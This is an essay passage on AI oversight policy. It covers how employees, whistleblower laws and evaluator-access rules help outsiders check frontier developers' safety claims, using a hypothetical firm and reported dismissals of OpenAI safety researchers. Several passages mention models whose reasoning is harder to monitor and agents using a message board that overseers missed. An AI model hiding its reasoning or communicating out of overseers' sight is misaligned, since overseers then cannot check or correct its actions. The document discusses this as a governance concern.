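Such a test would be slow to give an answer because there are few frontier developers. If outsiders examined 12 randomly chosen reports and found serious omissions in three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Narrowing that range would take several years of examinations, during which both the models and the evaluators' methods would change. Until then, evaluators can make individual reports more informative by publishing an estimate of how much of the evidence they saw, as the Hugging Face investigators did with their 100 random messages.

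## Employees as a source of private information

Larkfield's employees already know most of what an evaluator would have to discover. The biology team knows about the 14 volunteers, and the engineers who closed the test account know about the January lapse. If Larkfield told a regulator that its model gives no meaningful help with dangerous biology, anyone on the biology team could contradict it.

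Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees in interviews "tell you what you're missing." Suppose Larkfield keeps 1,000 sets of logs and an embedded evaluator has time to read 50. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of opening the set that records the lapse. If an engineer tells her to check the test accounts for January, she will almost certainly find it, and she won't have to take the engineer's word because the log is evidence.

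### The arithmetic of many insiders

Suppose 100 people at Larkfield know about the lapse, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that somebody talks is about 63%.

This gives Larkfield a stronger reason to report itself. If the regulator already had a 20% chance of finding out by other means, the total chance of discovery rises to about 71% (1 − 0.8 × 0.37). With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of staying silent rises from $200,000 to about $710,000.

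Larkfield could limit knowledge of the lapse to five people, which would reduce the chance that any of them discloses it to about 5%. But it would also hide the lapse from staff who could prevent the next one. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although colleagues had identified it a week earlier. Deliberate secrecy would make such failures more common.

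The 63% figure also holds only if employees decide independently, which they don't when they share the same fear. Suppose that at nine companies out of ten, fear of dismissal keeps everyone silent, while at the tenth each employee has a 10% chance of talking. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance that somebody at a given company talks is only about 10%, because nobody talks at the other nine. Adding another 100 insiders would barely change it.

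The threat of losing money can also keep a whole workforce from speaking out. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024. It barred former employees from ever criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that it would not do so or enforce the ban on criticism.

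### Who exposes corporate fraud

In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, while auditors exposed 10%, even though they had a right to see the companies' books. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, exposed only 7%.

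In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking up.

Rewards seem to have made a difference. Under a federal law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available. Health care also differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew of others and kept quiet.

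### Legal protections and rewards

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report critical incidents, also protects some employees who report concerns. Congress has been considering a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Neither offers a reward for reporting, whereas the SEC has paid whistleblowers for information for more than a decade.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SEC programme |
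|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees who report to the SEC |
| Whom they may tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or power to fix the problem | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers | The SEC |
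| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A breach of securities law |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court order, and legal costs if the employee wins | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Reward | None | None | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |

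SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on how the company is responding.

Larkfield's biologists would probably qualify for this protection, but a recruiter who overheard them might not. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may tell, so an engineer who reports the January lapse to an embedded evaluator has weaker protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

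Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023. A reward on the same terms would do little under SB 53, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. Even without that threshold, the largest reward, 30% of the penalty, would be $300,000, a poor return for someone risking a career at a frontier developer. If the fine were $1.2 billion, the smallest reward, 10%, would be $120 million. The SEC's programme could already cover some AI cases, for instance if Larkfield had misled its investors about the results of its safety tests. But because these rewards depend on a penalty, they would give nobody a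 reason to report a danger that involved no violation.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the events before the firings. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff saw that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher.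 OpenAI fired them a week later. Balesni says the investigators named the outside researcher, whom they suspected of the leak, as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but says he first removed company secrets and got permission for the conversation.

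Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. In posts quoted by Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

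Korbak and Balesni believe the real reason was their campaign to keep models' reasoning readable. They had wanted the whole industry to avoid designs that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also alleges a "significant breach of trust" that their public letter does not mention. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns and says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI says it had not approved the Signal app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

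ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, so the public doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether any secret reached someone who should not have had it. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees who messaged outsiders on Signal but had not criticised the company. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can punish a real breach more harshly when the employee is a nuisance.

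OpenAI's denial can't show its remaining staff whether it retaliated because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but the three could waive that privacy. An independent lawyer could then read the file and publish a conclusion without revealing any secrets.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but such fear would be unsurprising after three people closely involved with outside evaluators lost their jobs on the same day.

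### A written rule for talking to evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi).

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. But every authority it names is a government body, and its examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation. Under such a policy, a Larkfield engineer could safely tell the attorney general about the January lapse but would be taking a risk by telling the evaluator at the next desk. Other developers may have worse policies. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers,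 called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer at the time of its review. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none by then.

Anthropic keeps a short list of subjects closed to METR, which means the company decides in advance what is secret and employees don't have to guess. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. OpenAI's later list of approved employees is also clear, but employees who aren't on it can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's assessors without OpenAI knowing.

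A rule that protected both candour and secrets could have five terms:

- Any employee may speak to a named evaluator without telling a manager, except about a short written list of closed subjects.
- They use a channel that the company provides but cannot read. An independent custodian keeps the messages and opens them only if there is specific evidence of a leak.
- An employee who is unsure whether a subject is closed gets a written answer within two working days and may rely on it.
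- The evaluator keeps the information within the evaluation team and does not reveal who supplied it.
- The company may dismiss someone over these contacts only after stating in writing which term they broke, and the employee can appeal to a body outside management.

Parts of this already exist. METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, even in conversation, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see what the model writes (METR, 2026). Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could also hear employees' appeals.

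The custodian would have helped most in Korbak's case. Some of the messages had disappeared, so OpenAI could not check what the researchers had said, and the researchers could not use the messages to prove their innocence. A complete record would have protected whichever side was telling the truth. Balesni could have produced a written permission showing what it covered. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose stated offence did not involve an evaluator.

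The list of subjects employees can't discuss would be the hardest part to write. Model architecture is a real trade secret, but it was also what worried the researchers, so a complete ban on discussing it would have blocked their most important warning. The rule should let employees describe a design's effect on safety without explaining how the design works. OpenAI did this itself when it said in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

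### Leaks, mistakes and partisan insiders

Leaks can do serious damage. If an employee published the best of the 14 volunteers' plans or the design of Larkfield's monitoring, nobody could make that information secret again. Employees can also be mistaken. For example, an engineer who sees one alarming log may not know that another team has already fixed the fault.

Some employees also hold strong views about AI risk, which may lead them to see danger in an ordinary result. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. But an investigator who can get the relevant log or test record does not need to trust the employee who pointed to it, because the employee's views don't affect what it contains.

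A confidential channel to a regulator limits both the exposure of secrets and the spread of false accusations, because officials can keep the information private and check it before anyone publishes it. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports a year, of which ten are correct. Publishing them all would spread 40 false accusations. If the regulator instead obtains the relevant documents, confirms nine of the ten correct reports and wrongly upholds two of the other 40, nine of the 11 accusations it acts on are true.

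The regulator needs competent staff to do this, and it has to protect its sources. If only five people know about the January lapse and the regulator asks Larkfield for that day's log, Larkfield will know that one of the five talked. A request for every access log from January to March would reveal less about the source.

A regulator may also fail to act on a report. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law can protect an employee who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if evidence may be destroyed. SB 53 has no such provision. It would not protect a Larkfield biologist who reported the volunteer test to California's attorney general, heard nothing, and then went to a newspaper.
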